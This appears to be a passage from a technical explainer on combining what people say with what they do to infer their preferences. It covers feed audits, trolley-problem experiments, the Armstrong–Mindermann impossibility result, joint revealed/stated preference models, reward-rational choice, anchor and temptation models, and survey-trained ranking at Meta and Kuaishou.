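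Suppose the singer's songs keep this person listening for 20 minutes at a time, while calm music keeps them listening for only 5. The algorithm gets more listening time from the singer unless the person refuses more than three-quarters of those songs (1 − 5/20), and refusing them means losing whatever enjoyment they would have brought. Steering is even harder if many other users do want the singer, because the algorithm starts from data about all users.

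Refusing is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. In a simplified, invented example, a person has to refuse three songs, losing 1 point of value each time, and every later recommendation is then worth 0.25 points more. The gains make up for the loss after 12 recommendations. Shirali proves that each type of user in the model has a threshold of this kind, and that users who don't look that far ahead end up serving the algorithm's goal. A small deliberate signal, such as an extra click, can make the threshold much lower. If one click lost the person 0.5 points and had the same effect as the three refusals, the gains would make up for the loss after two recommendations.

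The analysis assumes that users follow a consistent plan and that the algorithm can work out that plan, so real users may find steering harder. Steering also makes usage logs harder to interpret. Someone who keeps refusing a singer may like the songs and be trying to get rid of them, while someone who never refuses may have found steering too much trouble. A "less like this" button makes the user's wishes clearer, but only by collecting feedback.

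### Evidence from social media feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's choice of tweets with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 US users. One contained the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm, which predicts engagement, would have shown. The other contained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user rated both sets, mixed together in random order, so differences between people can't explain the results.

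Users preferred the algorithm's tweets to recent ones only slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the recent ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets the algorithm chose were much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm chooses. Users' behaviour was therefore evidence for the algorithm, while their stated preferences were weak evidence for it overall and evidence against it for political tweets. But the time measurements came from other users, so we can't tell from the audit how often a person's behaviour conflicted with their own stated preferences.

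Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets that person most wanted, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. It had less anger, partisanship and hostility between political groups than the algorithm's feed. However, nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, and attacks on the other side remained about as common. The feed also contained fewer tweets from the other side, which largely explains why it was less partisan.

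Stated preferences can therefore also be biased. When the researchers used hostility to break ties between tweets that a user wanted equally, the feed became much less hostile without favouring the user's own side. They warn that 20 tweets is a small selection and that the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them. A platform, with more tweets to choose from, could find more civil tweets from the other side.

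Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, measured both kinds of preference in the same 20 Americans, aged 19 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. Half of the posts came from low-quality sources, such as conspiracy pages. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts from the same categories, according to how much they wanted similar content in an ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them significantly more.

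This result can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers excluded four people for not having one. A person counted as having a gap if they engaged with low-quality news in the mock feed and then gave that category no more than one of the ten coins. The two measures also differ in ways that have nothing to do with impulse. People had to give up one kind of post to get more of another when they divided the coins, but they could react to as many posts in the mock feed as they liked. And because the posts were different, somebody might have liked a particular post without wanting more of its kind. One participant described liking a conspiracy post once and then receiving many similar ones.

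In a follow-up interview, participants used 15 posts to design a feed for an imagined person. Most favoured accuracy and balance, and their feeds resembled an engagement-based ranking less than random feeds did. The feeds were about as politically mixed as the engagement-based one, unlike the feeds based on stated preferences in the Twitter audit. People may want balance for others and agreeable posts for themselves, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. Four participants made feeds close to an engagement-based one, two of them because they were trying to think like a social media company.

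### Imagined choices and real ones

Sometimes a developer can't observe the behaviour it cares about, so it asks people what they would do. Economists do the same when they ask how much people would pay for something without a market price, such as a cleaner lake. People may name a larger sum than they would actually pay, which economists call hypothetical bias. If everyone names double what they would pay for each project, the survey still ranks the projects correctly, but it can make a project look worth its cost when it isn't.

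Imagined moral choices can be misleading too. Bostyn and colleagues (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, told each student that five mice would receive a painful electric shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to shock one mouse instead. Of the 192 students who faced this choice in a laboratory, 16% did not press the button. Of 83 others who only imagined it, 34% said they would not. No mouse was shocked, but most students were uncomfortable and few were certain that the shocks were fake.

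The difference is probably real, but the researchers filled the laboratory group first and gave the remaining students the imagined version, rather than assigning everyone at random. It is also unclear whether the wish to give a respectable answer explains the difference. Bostyn and colleagues consider it possible that some people think refusing to cause harm looks better, and also that others misjudge how they would feel in front of the cages.

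All the students had also answered ten imagined dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Each one-unit increase in their approval of such sacrifices multiplied the odds that they would press the imagined button by 2.14. For the real button, the odds ratio was 1.35, which was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that imagined dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour.

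That conclusion is too strong for the data. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the real choice of roughly 0.7 to 2.7, which includes 2.14. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, a reply to critics, Bostyn and Roets (2019) say that the study had at least a 97% chance of detecting an effect of that size. This is hard to accept given how wide the interval is. Students' answers did predict how much they doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt, so the answers measured something about them.

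A later, larger study by Bostyn's group, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, did find a link between people's answers to imagined dilemmas and their behaviour. It gave 794 people a choice between letting two volunteers receive real, painful shocks and redirecting the shock to a third. According to the abstract, the answers moderately predicted what people did, but Bostyn calls the connection very modest in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

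Each participant made the choice twice, and about a third switched. When the researchers asked why, many said they wanted to spread the pain fairly, so they spared whoever had already suffered. Without that explanation, an observer who saw only which buttons they pressed might have concluded that they had no settled principle.

### Why behaviour alone can't reveal mistakes

The impulsive user and the fair-minded participant are both easy to misjudge from behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that more observations don't remove this problem. They describe a person by what the person wants and by a "planner", the process that turns those wants into actions. An observer sees only the actions, and for any set of actions and any set of wants, some planner would produce those actions from those wants.

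Three extreme explanations, for example, fit everything a person does:

| Explanation | What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | To do exactly what they do | Always takes the action they want most |
| Perfectly irrational | To avoid everything they do | Always takes the action they want least |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Acts the same way whatever they want |

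Watching for longer doesn't help. The proof holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, because all three explanations correctly predict that behaviour.

Scientists often choose the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's actions, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the actions themselves. The extreme explanations need only a few more lines than that, so they are among the simplest available.

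A sensible explanation, in which the person wants certain things and makes certain mistakes, probably needs a longer program. It has to specify every bias in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. The researchers argue for this at length, but only as a conjecture. They do prove that reversing a sensible explanation, so that the person wants the opposite and always chooses in the opposite way, hardly changes its length. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore can't even settle whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it.

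The logistic choice model has the same ambiguity. Its predictions depend on β(uA − uB), so reversing the sign of β and swapping uA and uB leaves every probability unchanged. Analysts avoid this by assuming that β is never negative, meaning that people tend to choose what they value. This assumption is reasonable, but choices alone can't confirm it.

One objection is that simplicity depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that somebody could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but their result covers languages in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. A more practical objection is that a developer who only needs to predict what people will do next doesn't have to separate what people want from the mistakes they make. An assistant that is supposed to help people does have to, because otherwise it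 may help them repeat their mistakes.

Asking people what they want still leaves their answers to be interpreted, because speaking is also behaviour. The same actions and statements would fit a person who always says the opposite of what they mean, so the developer has to assume that people usually try to tell the truth about their aims. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, since they concern what counts as acting well. They do not consider the problem hopeless, because people often agree about when somebody is making a mistake and must therefore share some of these assumptions. With a few of them in place, more data may be enough to work out the rest.

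The agreement has limits, though. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Developers should therefore state their assumptions, as Kleinberg and colleagues do when they side with the reflective self.

Zhao and colleagues recorded 12 people's computer use for at least four days and had a language model infer the motives behind it. An assistant that used these inferences met people's underlying needs significantly better and was no less useful for the immediate task. But they learned this by asking the participants, so they still needed words to check their reading of behaviour.

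### When people break a norm

A norm consists of what people expect of one another, and people can break a rule that they and everyone around them accept. Shopkeepers may therefore have a norm against false "last chance" sales even though the logs show that many of them hold such sales.

Suppose that a false claim brings extra profit worth 2 on the scale of the logistic choice model, and that the norm against it is worth 1. At β = 1, 73% of shopkeepers will make the false claim, compared with 88% without the norm. Most shopkeepers break the norm, yet it more than doubles the share who stay honest, from 12% to 27%. To detect this effect, the developer has to compare situations in which the strength of the norm or the temptation differs, because a single rate of violation shows only that shopkeepers often break the norm.

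Bostyn and colleagues report that, in an experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues (*What we say and what we do*, 2012), people were more willing to harm others for money when the choice was real than when they imagined it. The money probably mattered more to them once it was real, and it would be odd to infer that they recognised no norm against hurting people for profit.

People's reactions to a violation are better evidence of whether a norm exists than the violation itself. Shopkeepers who hide a false claim, make excuses for it or criticise a competitor for doing the same probably recognise a norm against it. If they discuss it openly and nobody objects, there may be no such norm. Obedience is ambiguous too, because a shopkeeper may avoid false claims only to avoid a fine.

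### Choosing between the two

The developer shouldn't put much weight on the 80% of warnings that were deleted, because even shopkeepers who welcome the warning have to delete it. How often they also remove the words "last chance" would be more informative. If they rarely do, they may mostly have given the survey answers that sound respectable, or they may want the warning but find the extra sales too tempting. The developer would then need to ask them why. If the survey and the behaviour are both informative, the developer can combine them statistically instead of choosing one.

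| Situation | Better evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People know the alternatives and bear the consequences of their choice | Behaviour | A false impression would cost them something |
| One answer sounds much more respectable than the others | Behaviour | Giving that answer is free |
| The developer wants to know what people will do in an unfamiliar situation | Behaviour in a realistic trial | People may misjudge how they will react |
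| The action is quick, habitual or hard to stop | Words, after time to reflect | People may regret what they did |
| People did not notice the option they would prefer, or nobody offered it | Words | They could not have chosen it |
| The same action could have several motives | Words | People can explain which one applied |
| Users are trying to teach an algorithm | Words | They may refuse things they like |
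| The question is about a norm | Words about what people expect and condemn | People break norms that they accept |

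## Combining feedback and behaviour in one estimate

Bayes' rule, which the Dawid-Skene method uses to combine the answers of several raters, can also combine one person's words with that person's behaviour. Suppose a user asks a social media platform for fewer outrage posts, then clicks on 7 of the next 10 it shows. Earlier research suggests that 85% of people who want fewer such posts say so, as do 30% of the rest. People who want fewer click on 50% of the outrage posts they see, and the rest click on 60%. If the platform starts from even odds, the odds that this user really wants fewer are

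(0.85 / 0.30) × (0.5 / 0.6)⁷ × (0.5 / 0.4)³ = 2.83 × 0.545 = 1.54

or a probability of 61%. The request alone would have given 74%. Each click counts slightly against it, and each post the user ignored counts slightly in its favour.

If the user instead clicks on 70 of 100 posts, the share is the same, but the factor for the clicks becomes 0.545¹⁰, or 0.0023, and the probability falls to 0.7%. Platforms record far more clicks than requests, so by this calculation they could ignore almost anything their users ask for.

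### Why the clicks count for too much

The calculation is wrong because it treats every click as independent evidence. On a day with upsetting news, a user may click on every outrage post in sight, and ten such clicks reveal little more than one. Survey statisticians allow for clusters like this by replacing the number of observations, n, with a smaller effective number:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

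Here m is the number of posts in each session, and ρ is the correlation between clicks in the same session. With ten sessions of ten posts and a ρ of 0.3, the 100 posts give as much information as 27 independent ones. The probability then rises from 0.7% to 35%.

People who want the same thing also differ in how much they click. Some of those who want fewer outrage posts click on most of the ones they see, which may be why they want fewer. Suppose individual click rates follow a beta distribution around each of the two averages, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

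| Posts clicked | Probability if everyone in a group has the same click rate | Probability if click rates vary within each group |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 61% | 68% |
| 70 of 100 | 0.7% | 62% |
| 70% of an unlimited number | 0% | 60% |

Extra clicks now make little difference. They make the estimate of this user's click rate more precise, but both groups include people with a click rate of 70%.

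The estimate also depends on the rates assumed for what people say. If outrage is so unfashionable that 60% of people who don't mind it also ask for less, the request is weaker evidence, and the original 61% falls to 44%. To estimate any of these rates, the platform needs a sample of users whose wishes it has established in some other way, such as through long interviews.

### Estimating the noise in each source

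Transport planners have a similar problem when they forecast how many people would use a train service that doesn't exist yet. The service has no ticket sales to measure, and people may overstate in a survey how much they would use it. In 1990 Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa published a method that estimates one set of preferences from both actual choices and survey answers. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada applied it to a Japanese railway in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data* (1991).

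The method uses two logistic choice models with a shared part. The probability of choosing option i is proportional to

exp(Vᵢ + aᵢ) for actual choices

exp(μ(Vᵢ + sᵢ)) for survey answers

V is a weighted sum of the option's features, such as time and cost, with the same weights in both models. The term a covers influences that appear only in real choices, and s covers those that appear only in the survey, including bias and any features that don't exist yet. The scale parameter μ is the precision of the survey choices relative to real choices, so it is below 1 if the survey answers are noisier. The analyst finds the weights and μ that make both sets of choices most probable.

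In the shopkeeper case, suppose two features matter: whether an email avoids misleading customers and how many minutes of editing it saves. If the survey gives these features weights of 0.8 and 0.4 and the logs give 1.6 and 0.8, honesty is worth two minutes of editing in both. The survey weights are half as large because the survey is noisier, so μ is 0.5. If the logs gave 0.4 and 0.8 instead, honesty would be worth two minutes in the survey but only half a minute in the logs, and no value of μ could reconcile the two.

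Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test for this in 1993. The analyst fits a separate model to each source and a joint model to both, then calculates

statistic = 2 × (L_actual + L_survey − L_joint)

where each L is the logarithm of the probability that a fitted model gives to the observed choices. The joint model always fits somewhat worse, because it has fewer parameters to adjust. If the trade-offs really are the same, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of parameters saved. A larger value than chance would explain means that the analyst should not pool the sources as they stand. If they pass, the analyst can go on to test whether μ differs from 1.

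On the Japanese route, 4 of the 26 daily trains had higher-grade carriages at no extra cost, and these trains were always full. Ticket sales therefore couldn't show how many more people would take them if more of them ran. The researchers used the actual choices of 255 travellers, along with 434 survey answers from bus and car passengers about possible improvements.

| | Actual choices | Survey answers | Joint model |
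|---|---|---|---|
| Value of an hour saved on a business trip | 1,500 yen | 400 yen | 560 yen |
| Log-likelihood (L) | −149.25 | −271.18 | −427.59 |
| Number of parameters | 6 | 7 | 10 |

These figures give a test statistic of 14.3. With three degrees of freedom, anything above 7.8 is significant at the 5% level, so the test rejects the hypothesis that the two sources have the same trade-offs. The joint estimate of 560 yen is therefore a compromise between conflicting sources, and a developer who gets such a result should estimate the differing weights separately for each source.

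However, the test assumes independent answers, and the 434 answers came from just over 100 people, so the evidence against pooling is weaker than it looks. The survey model also left out the rail passengers, so the disagreement may come from comparing different people rather than from a gap between what people say and what they do. All three values of time are rough, because none of the estimated weights for travel time on business trips was statistically significant.

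The estimate of μ was 1.33, not significantly different from 1, so the survey answers showed no sign of being noisier than real choices. The joint model predicted that increasing the number of higher-grade trains to 13 a day would add about 289,000 rail trips a year, while cutting travel time by 10% would add 12,000.

To make these forecasts, Morikawa and colleagues estimated people's general liking for each mode of transport from their actual choices and discarded the estimate from the survey. That makes sense for predicting ticket sales. But a developer who wants to know what shopkeepers would endorse on reflection might have reason to do the opposite. If shopkeepers favour honest emails more in their survey answers than in their logged choices, the model can include that difference without showing what causes it.

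Hensher, Rose and Greene (2007) object in *Combining RP and SP data* that the usual way of fitting these models treats one person's repeated answers as independent, the same mistake as in the click example. They add random terms that stay the same across all of a person's answers. Their model also allows people's actual choices to affect their survey answers, since habit can make people favour what they already use and frustration can turn them against it. In data on commuters in six Australian cities, their model fitted significantly better than the usual one, though they found no significant effect of actual choices on survey answers.

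### A separate precision for each kind of feedback

AI researchers use a very similar model to train systems on several kinds of feedback. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats everything a person does in response to a system as a choice among options, even if nobody listed the options. Someone who switches off a robot could have let it carry on, so the robot can infer that the person preferred it to stop. The analyst specifies the options and what each would mean for the system's behaviour. The probability of choosing option c is then proportional to exp(β × r(c)), where r(c) is how much the person values the resulting behaviour.

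| What the shopkeeper does | Options the analyst might assume |
|---|---|
| Compares two emails | Email A or email B |
| Deletes the warning | The email with the warning or without it |
| Rewrites the email | Every email the shopkeeper could have written |
| Stops the assistant halfway | The unfinished email or the finished one |

Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong set of options can lead to wrong conclusions. The second row is an example because it leaves out the separate window that some shopkeepers would have preferred.

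Each kind of feedback can have its own β, and the ratio between two of them plays the same role as μ in the transport model. Suppose a developer knows that one of two emails is better by 1 but not which. In a careful survey, a user picks A four times and B once. In the logs, the user's behaviour favours B 12 times and A 8 times. Each observation shifts the log odds by β towards the email it favours. With a β of 2 for the survey and 0.2 for the logs, the total is 2 × 3 − 0.2 × 4 = 5.2 in favour of A, so the probability that A is better is 99%. If the developer uses a β of 1 for both, the total is 3 − 4 = −1, and the probability falls to 27%.

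Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) measured how much the choice of β matters in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They simulated people giving feedback to a robot that moves around a grid. To estimate β, they gave each simulated person a known goal and observed how closely the feedback followed it. Twenty pieces of feedback on four such goals were enough for the estimate. When feedback was very noisy, the estimated β gave much better results than the default of 1, and about as good as the true value.

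Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If a person never makes mistakes, their true preferences fit the data at least as well as any others, whatever β the analyst assumes. But if the person makes a mistake and the analyst assumes a high β, that mistake counts heavily against their true preferences. If the better option has an advantage of 1, the probability of a mistaken choice under the model is 27% at β = 1 but only 0.7% at β = 5. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise analysts who are unsure to choose a low β.

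A robot that decides which kind of feedback to request also needs a good estimate of β. Demonstrations were the most informative when people were precise, because a demonstrator chooses among many possible actions. Comparisons were more informative when people were error-prone, even with the same β for both kinds of feedback, because having only two options gives an error-prone person fewer ways to give a useless answer.

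Estimating β can also partly make up for systematic bias. It helped when simulated people were short-sighted but not when they were over-optimistic. In a small study, seven real people guided a robot with deliberately slippery controls. Estimating β improved what the robot learned from their demonstrations but made little difference to what it learned from comparisons, which they answered almost perfectly.

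This way of estimating β requires people to pursue a goal someone else has set. For instance, a developer could ask raters to judge emails only by how clear they are to customers, and check their answers against a test of customers' understanding. But raters may take more or less care when they judge by their own values.

A different approach is to train a separate reward model on each kind of feedback and then combine the models. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* does this with six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments. With error-free feedback, descriptions of which situations are good or bad generally worked best, but demonstrations did better in one environment. A developer therefore can't assume one kind is always the most useful.

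### Using one clear signal to interpret the rest

The methods so far estimate how noisy each source is. A developer can also start from a single signal whose meaning seems clear and use it to interpret the other signals. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, call such a signal an anchor. They used Twitter's "See less often" button, assuming that nobody presses it for a tweet they value.

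For example, suppose users press the button on 8% of the tweets they click on but don't value, and never on tweets they value. If they press it on 2.4% of all the tweets they click on, then 2.4 / 8, or 30%, of the tweets they clicked on were unwanted and 70% were valued. The platform can work this out even though users rarely press the button.

In general, let q₀ be the rate at which users press the button for tweets they don't value, and q₁ the rate for tweets they do value. For any combination of other behaviours b, such as clicking and then replying,

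P(b, pressed) = q₀ P(b, not valued) + q₁ P(b, valued)

P(b, not pressed) = (1 − q₀) P(b, not valued) + (1 − q₁) P(b, valued)

The platform can observe the left-hand sides. If it also knows q₀ and q₁, it has two equations with two unknowns. It can write them as z = Mx, where the matrix M contains the button rates, and solve them by inverting the matrix: x = M⁻¹z. The share of valued tweets among those with behaviour b is then

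v = (q₀ − s) / (q₀ − q₁)

where s is the share for which users pressed the button. The method relies on three assumptions:

- Whatever else users do, they press the button at different rates for tweets they value and tweets they don't. Otherwise q₀ − q₁ is zero and the matrix has no inverse.
- Pressing the button doesn't influence the other behaviours.
- Once a user has pressed the button, the behaviours that led up to it reveal nothing more about whether they valued the tweet.

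Nobody can observe q₀ and q₁ directly, so the designer has to make more assumptions. For Twitter, Milli and colleagues assumed that a press always means the user did not value the tweet, that users value half of all tweets, and that certain behaviours influence others. To estimate how often people click on tweets they value, they compared notifications sent at random with notifications chosen by an algorithm, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the others.

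They fitted three versions of the model to three days of notifications about tweets, covering millions of users. The simplest version treats all behaviours as independent of one another, given whether the user valued the tweet. The second adds the steps that Twitter requires, such as opening a notification before replying. The full version also accounts for people who click on a notification to find out what it is and then press "See less often".

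| Behaviour | Chance the user valued the tweet: independent behaviours | Required steps added | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the notification | 0% | 32% | 65% |
| Watches a video | 0% | 25% | 77% |
| Follows a link | 0% | 32% | 84% |
| Replies | 36% | 57% | 93% |
| Turns off notifications | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the zeros in the independent version were negative probabilities that the researchers had raised to zero. Negative probabilities are a clear sign that the assumption of independence was badly wrong, as it was for the outrage clicks. In the middle version, most behaviours lowered the probability that the user valued the tweet below the initial 50%, because clicking and pressing the button often went together. The platform in the invented example would also be wrongly assuming independence if it used the button rate for all unwanted tweets, say 4%, instead of the 8%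 for those that users had clicked on. It would then conclude that 60% of the clicked tweets were unwanted, not 30%.

The full model also captures differences that a fixed score for each behaviour would miss. When a user opened a notification from the phone's home screen and then spent a long time in the app, the estimated chance that they valued the tweet was 91%. The chance was only 64% if they clicked on the notification from inside the app, since they might have stayed anyway.

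These results are plausible, but they are weak evidence that the model measures value. The researchers added the link between clicking and the button after the previous version gave results they didn't believe, so it isn't surprising that they found the final version's results more believable. They recommend comparing the estimates with survey answers and watching whether users complain or leave, but they mainly checked whether the pattern of results made sense.

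The estimates also depend on the assumption about the anchor. If users also pressed the button for 1% of the valued tweets they clicked on, the share of valued tweets in the example would be 80% instead of 70%. Positive signals are not necessarily safer anchors, because people on Twitter sometimes mark a tweet as a favourite only to save it for later or to end a conversation.

### Separating value from temptation

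A platform that has ratings as well as choices can use the difference between them. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, assume that every item offers a user some lasting value, which they call enrichment, and some immediate appeal, which they call temptation. Both affect what people choose and how they rate it afterwards:

choice score = C × enrichment + (1 − C) × temptation

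rating score = F × enrichment + (1 − F) × temptation

The key assumption is that F is larger than C, because people think more carefully when they rate something than when they pick it. Suppose C is 0.25, F is 0.75, and a video has a choice score of 6 and a rating score of 4. Solving the two equations gives an enrichment of 3 and a temptation of 7. If ratings reflected only enrichment (F = 1), the enrichment would be 4.

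In practice the platform knows neither the scores nor C and F, so it estimates them all together. It looks for values that predict people's ratings accurately and rarely give a rejected option a higher choice score than the one the person picked. (The formula printed in the paper has the sign of this second penalty reversed.)

Anwar and colleagues also consider what people would do instead of using the platform. Recommending the most enriching item is pointless if nobody chooses it, so their system picks the item with the highest

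P(chosen) × enrichment + (1 − P(chosen)) × average enrichment of the alternative

Suppose a documentary has an enrichment of 8 but only a 10% chance of being chosen, while a light science video has an enrichment of 6 and a 60% chance. If the alternative is online gambling, with an enrichment of 2, the documentary scores 2.6 and the science video 4.4. If the alternative is studying for an exam, with an enrichment of 7, the documentary scores higher, at 7.1 against 6.4, mostly because the student will probably ignore it and go back to studying.

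In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, this system gave users more enrichment than systems based on ratings or clicks alone, even when it had to estimate everything from past data. It also outperformed them in a test based on real film ratings from MovieLens. But MovieLens has no record of which recommended films people turned down, so the researchers simulated those choices. They also assumed that the ratings were unaffected by temptation and used their own model to generate people's behaviour. The tests therefore show that the method works if the model is right, but they don't show that the model describes real people.

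### Training a ranking system on surveys

Some large platforms now ask a small sample of users about what they have just seen, then train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes such a system for short videos. In randomly chosen sessions, Facebook asks users to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. A small model learns to predict whether the answer will be favourable. Its inputs include the main ranking system's predictions of what the user will do, such as like or share the video. Facebook then moves videos with a high predicted score slightly up the ranking and those with a low score down.

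Meta weights the answers to correct for differences in who responds. For example, if 4% of frequent users and 1% of occasional users respond, each answer from an occasional user should count four times as much. This works only if the people who ignored the survey would have answered like similar people who responded.

Before this, Facebook had inferred people's interests from simple rules. Of the videos that these rules identified as a good match, users agreed with only 48.3%. The new model raised this to 63.2%, and it found 66.1% of the good matches, up from 45.4%. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings increased by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

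When a system simply trains on survey answers and behaviour together, the answers can have almost no effect because they are so rare. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. Kuaishou shows a satisfaction question on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of those questions receive a response, so it gets less than one answer for every 10,000 views.

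Kuaishou's solution is to give the survey answers their own small set of parameters, which behavioural data cannot change. A further training step, based on direct preference optimisation, moves the main ranking towards videos that users called satisfying. When Li and colleagues tested the system with one part removed at a time, results worsened most when they removed the separate parameters near the model's input. In a week-long test in two settings, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%, and watch time rose by about 0.5%.

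Kuaishou asks its question only after someone has watched at least seven seconds or half of the video. This ensures that people have an opinion, but it leaves out the videos they dislike enough to skip at once. The company can therefore learn which watched videos disappointed people, but little about the ones they disliked most.

Both companies present higher engagement as a sign of success, although users can spend longer on a platform and benefit less, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. The improved survey answers are better evidence, but both companies measured the improvement with the same kind of question they had used in training. A system trained to match videos to users' interests will do well on that test even if the videos waste users' time.

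In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) at Meta asked users in 18 countries whether a video matched their interests, whether it was worth their time, or how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Each question received about 59,000 to 76,000 answers. Answers about returning correlated at only 0.58 with answers about interests and 0.63 with answers about time well spent, so a system trained on one question would rank some videos differently from one trained on another.

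Bakhshi and colleagues judged the questions by how well they predicted whether users came back the next day. A model that used only behaviour and background information was right 78% of the time. Adding the question about returning raised this to 83%, while the other two questions made no significant difference. But a question about returning will naturally predict next-day visits better than a question about something else. By choosing next-day visits as the test, the researchers had already decided that a good question was one that predicted whether users would return. A user who feels unable to stay away could truthfully answer "very likely" to that question and also say that the videos weren't worth their time.

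### Matching the method to the data

The choice of method depends mainly on what the developer has been able to collect.

| Data available | Method | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| One person's request and some of their behaviour | Bayes' rule | The developer knows how people with each wish tend to speak and act |
| Survey choices and actual choices involving the same features | Joint estimation | People make the same trade-offs in both |
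| Several kinds of feedback, and a task with a known goal | A separate β for each kind | Errors are mostly random, and people are as precise on the real task |
| A lot of behaviour and one rare but clear signal | Anchor model | The signal means what the developer thinks it means |
| Ratings and choices for the same items | Temptation model | Ratings reflect lasting value more than choices do |
| A lot of behaviour and a small random survey | Survey-trained ranking | People who don't answer resemble those who do |

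The developer's survey answers and logs for the shopkeepers both involve honesty and effort, so joint estimation is a natural start. If the assistant had a "don't warn me about this again" button, the developer could use clicks on it as an anchor instead.

Asking people helps a developer most when it knows little about them. In *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), MovieLens members guessed how they would rate films they had not yet seen. Their guesses correlated at 0.69 with their later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for systems the researchers trained on up to 33 million ratings. The trained systems did as well as the members where the site had plenty of data on both the member and the film. They were also about as good as members at ranking films by how much a given member would like them, so part of the members' advantage may have come from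 knowing how generously they usually rate films.

None of these methods can determine what a developer should count as value. The choice of anchor, like the choice of outcome to measure, decides whose interests count. An assistant anchored to a button that shopkeepers press could behave in the opposite way to one anchored to customers' complaints, even if both calculations were correct.

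## Checking the estimate and going back to the people asked

All these methods produce an estimate that the developer can't compare with a true answer. The developer can still check how well the estimate predicts new answers and behaviour, and whether processing the data differently would change the decision. If doubts remain, the developer can go back to the people it asked.

### The accuracy ceiling

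People's inconsistency limits how well any model can predict their answers. Suppose raters answer against their settled preference 8% of the time, which corresponds to a flip rate of about 15%. A model that knew every rater's settled preference would still match only 92% of single answers.

A real model is sometimes wrong about the preference too. If it is right with probability a, it matches an answer when the model and the rater are both right or both wrong. With an error rate of e, the match rate is

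m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

and solving for a gives

a = (m − e) / (1 − 2e)

A model that matches 85% of answers is therefore right about 92% of preferences. This assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the raters' mistakes. If both tend to be wrong on the same difficult questions, the formula slightly overestimates the model's accuracy.

The ceiling also depends on where the inconsistency comes from. A rater who tosses a coin on 30% of the questions also has a flip rate of 15%, but a perfect model could match only 85% of that rater's answers. A flip rate of 15% therefore puts the ceiling between 85% and 92%.

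In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used people's own consistency as a benchmark for models' predictions of their answers. They interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each and had models predict their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 79.5% of their answers. A model given each person's interview and other survey answers matched 72.8%, and one also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions matched 75.2%.

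If people's views stayed the same and their errors were independent, a perfect model would match between 79.5% and 89% (the square root of 0.795) of their answers. Guessing the most common answer for everybody matched 59.3%, so the model that matched 72.8% covered between 45% and 67% of the distance from that guess to a perfect model's score.

If the model has to predict a person's answer without any information about that person, disagreement among raters lowers the ceiling on its accuracy further. When 55% of raters prefer reply A and 45% prefer reply B, no single guess can match more than 55% of their answers, even if no rater makes a mistake.

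Estimating this kind of ceiling from a few raters per item is risky. If three people answer by tossing coins, the majority answer matches 75% of their answers on average, although nobody could predict more than 50% of new ones. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) examined a dataset of emotion labels with about 3.4 raters per text. The estimated share of a model's errors that no model could have avoided ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the estimation method. The only claim that passed all the paper's checks was that the share is at least about 33%. Inoshita recommends splitting the raters into two groups, estimating the ceiling from one and testing it against the other.

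### Tests on new evidence

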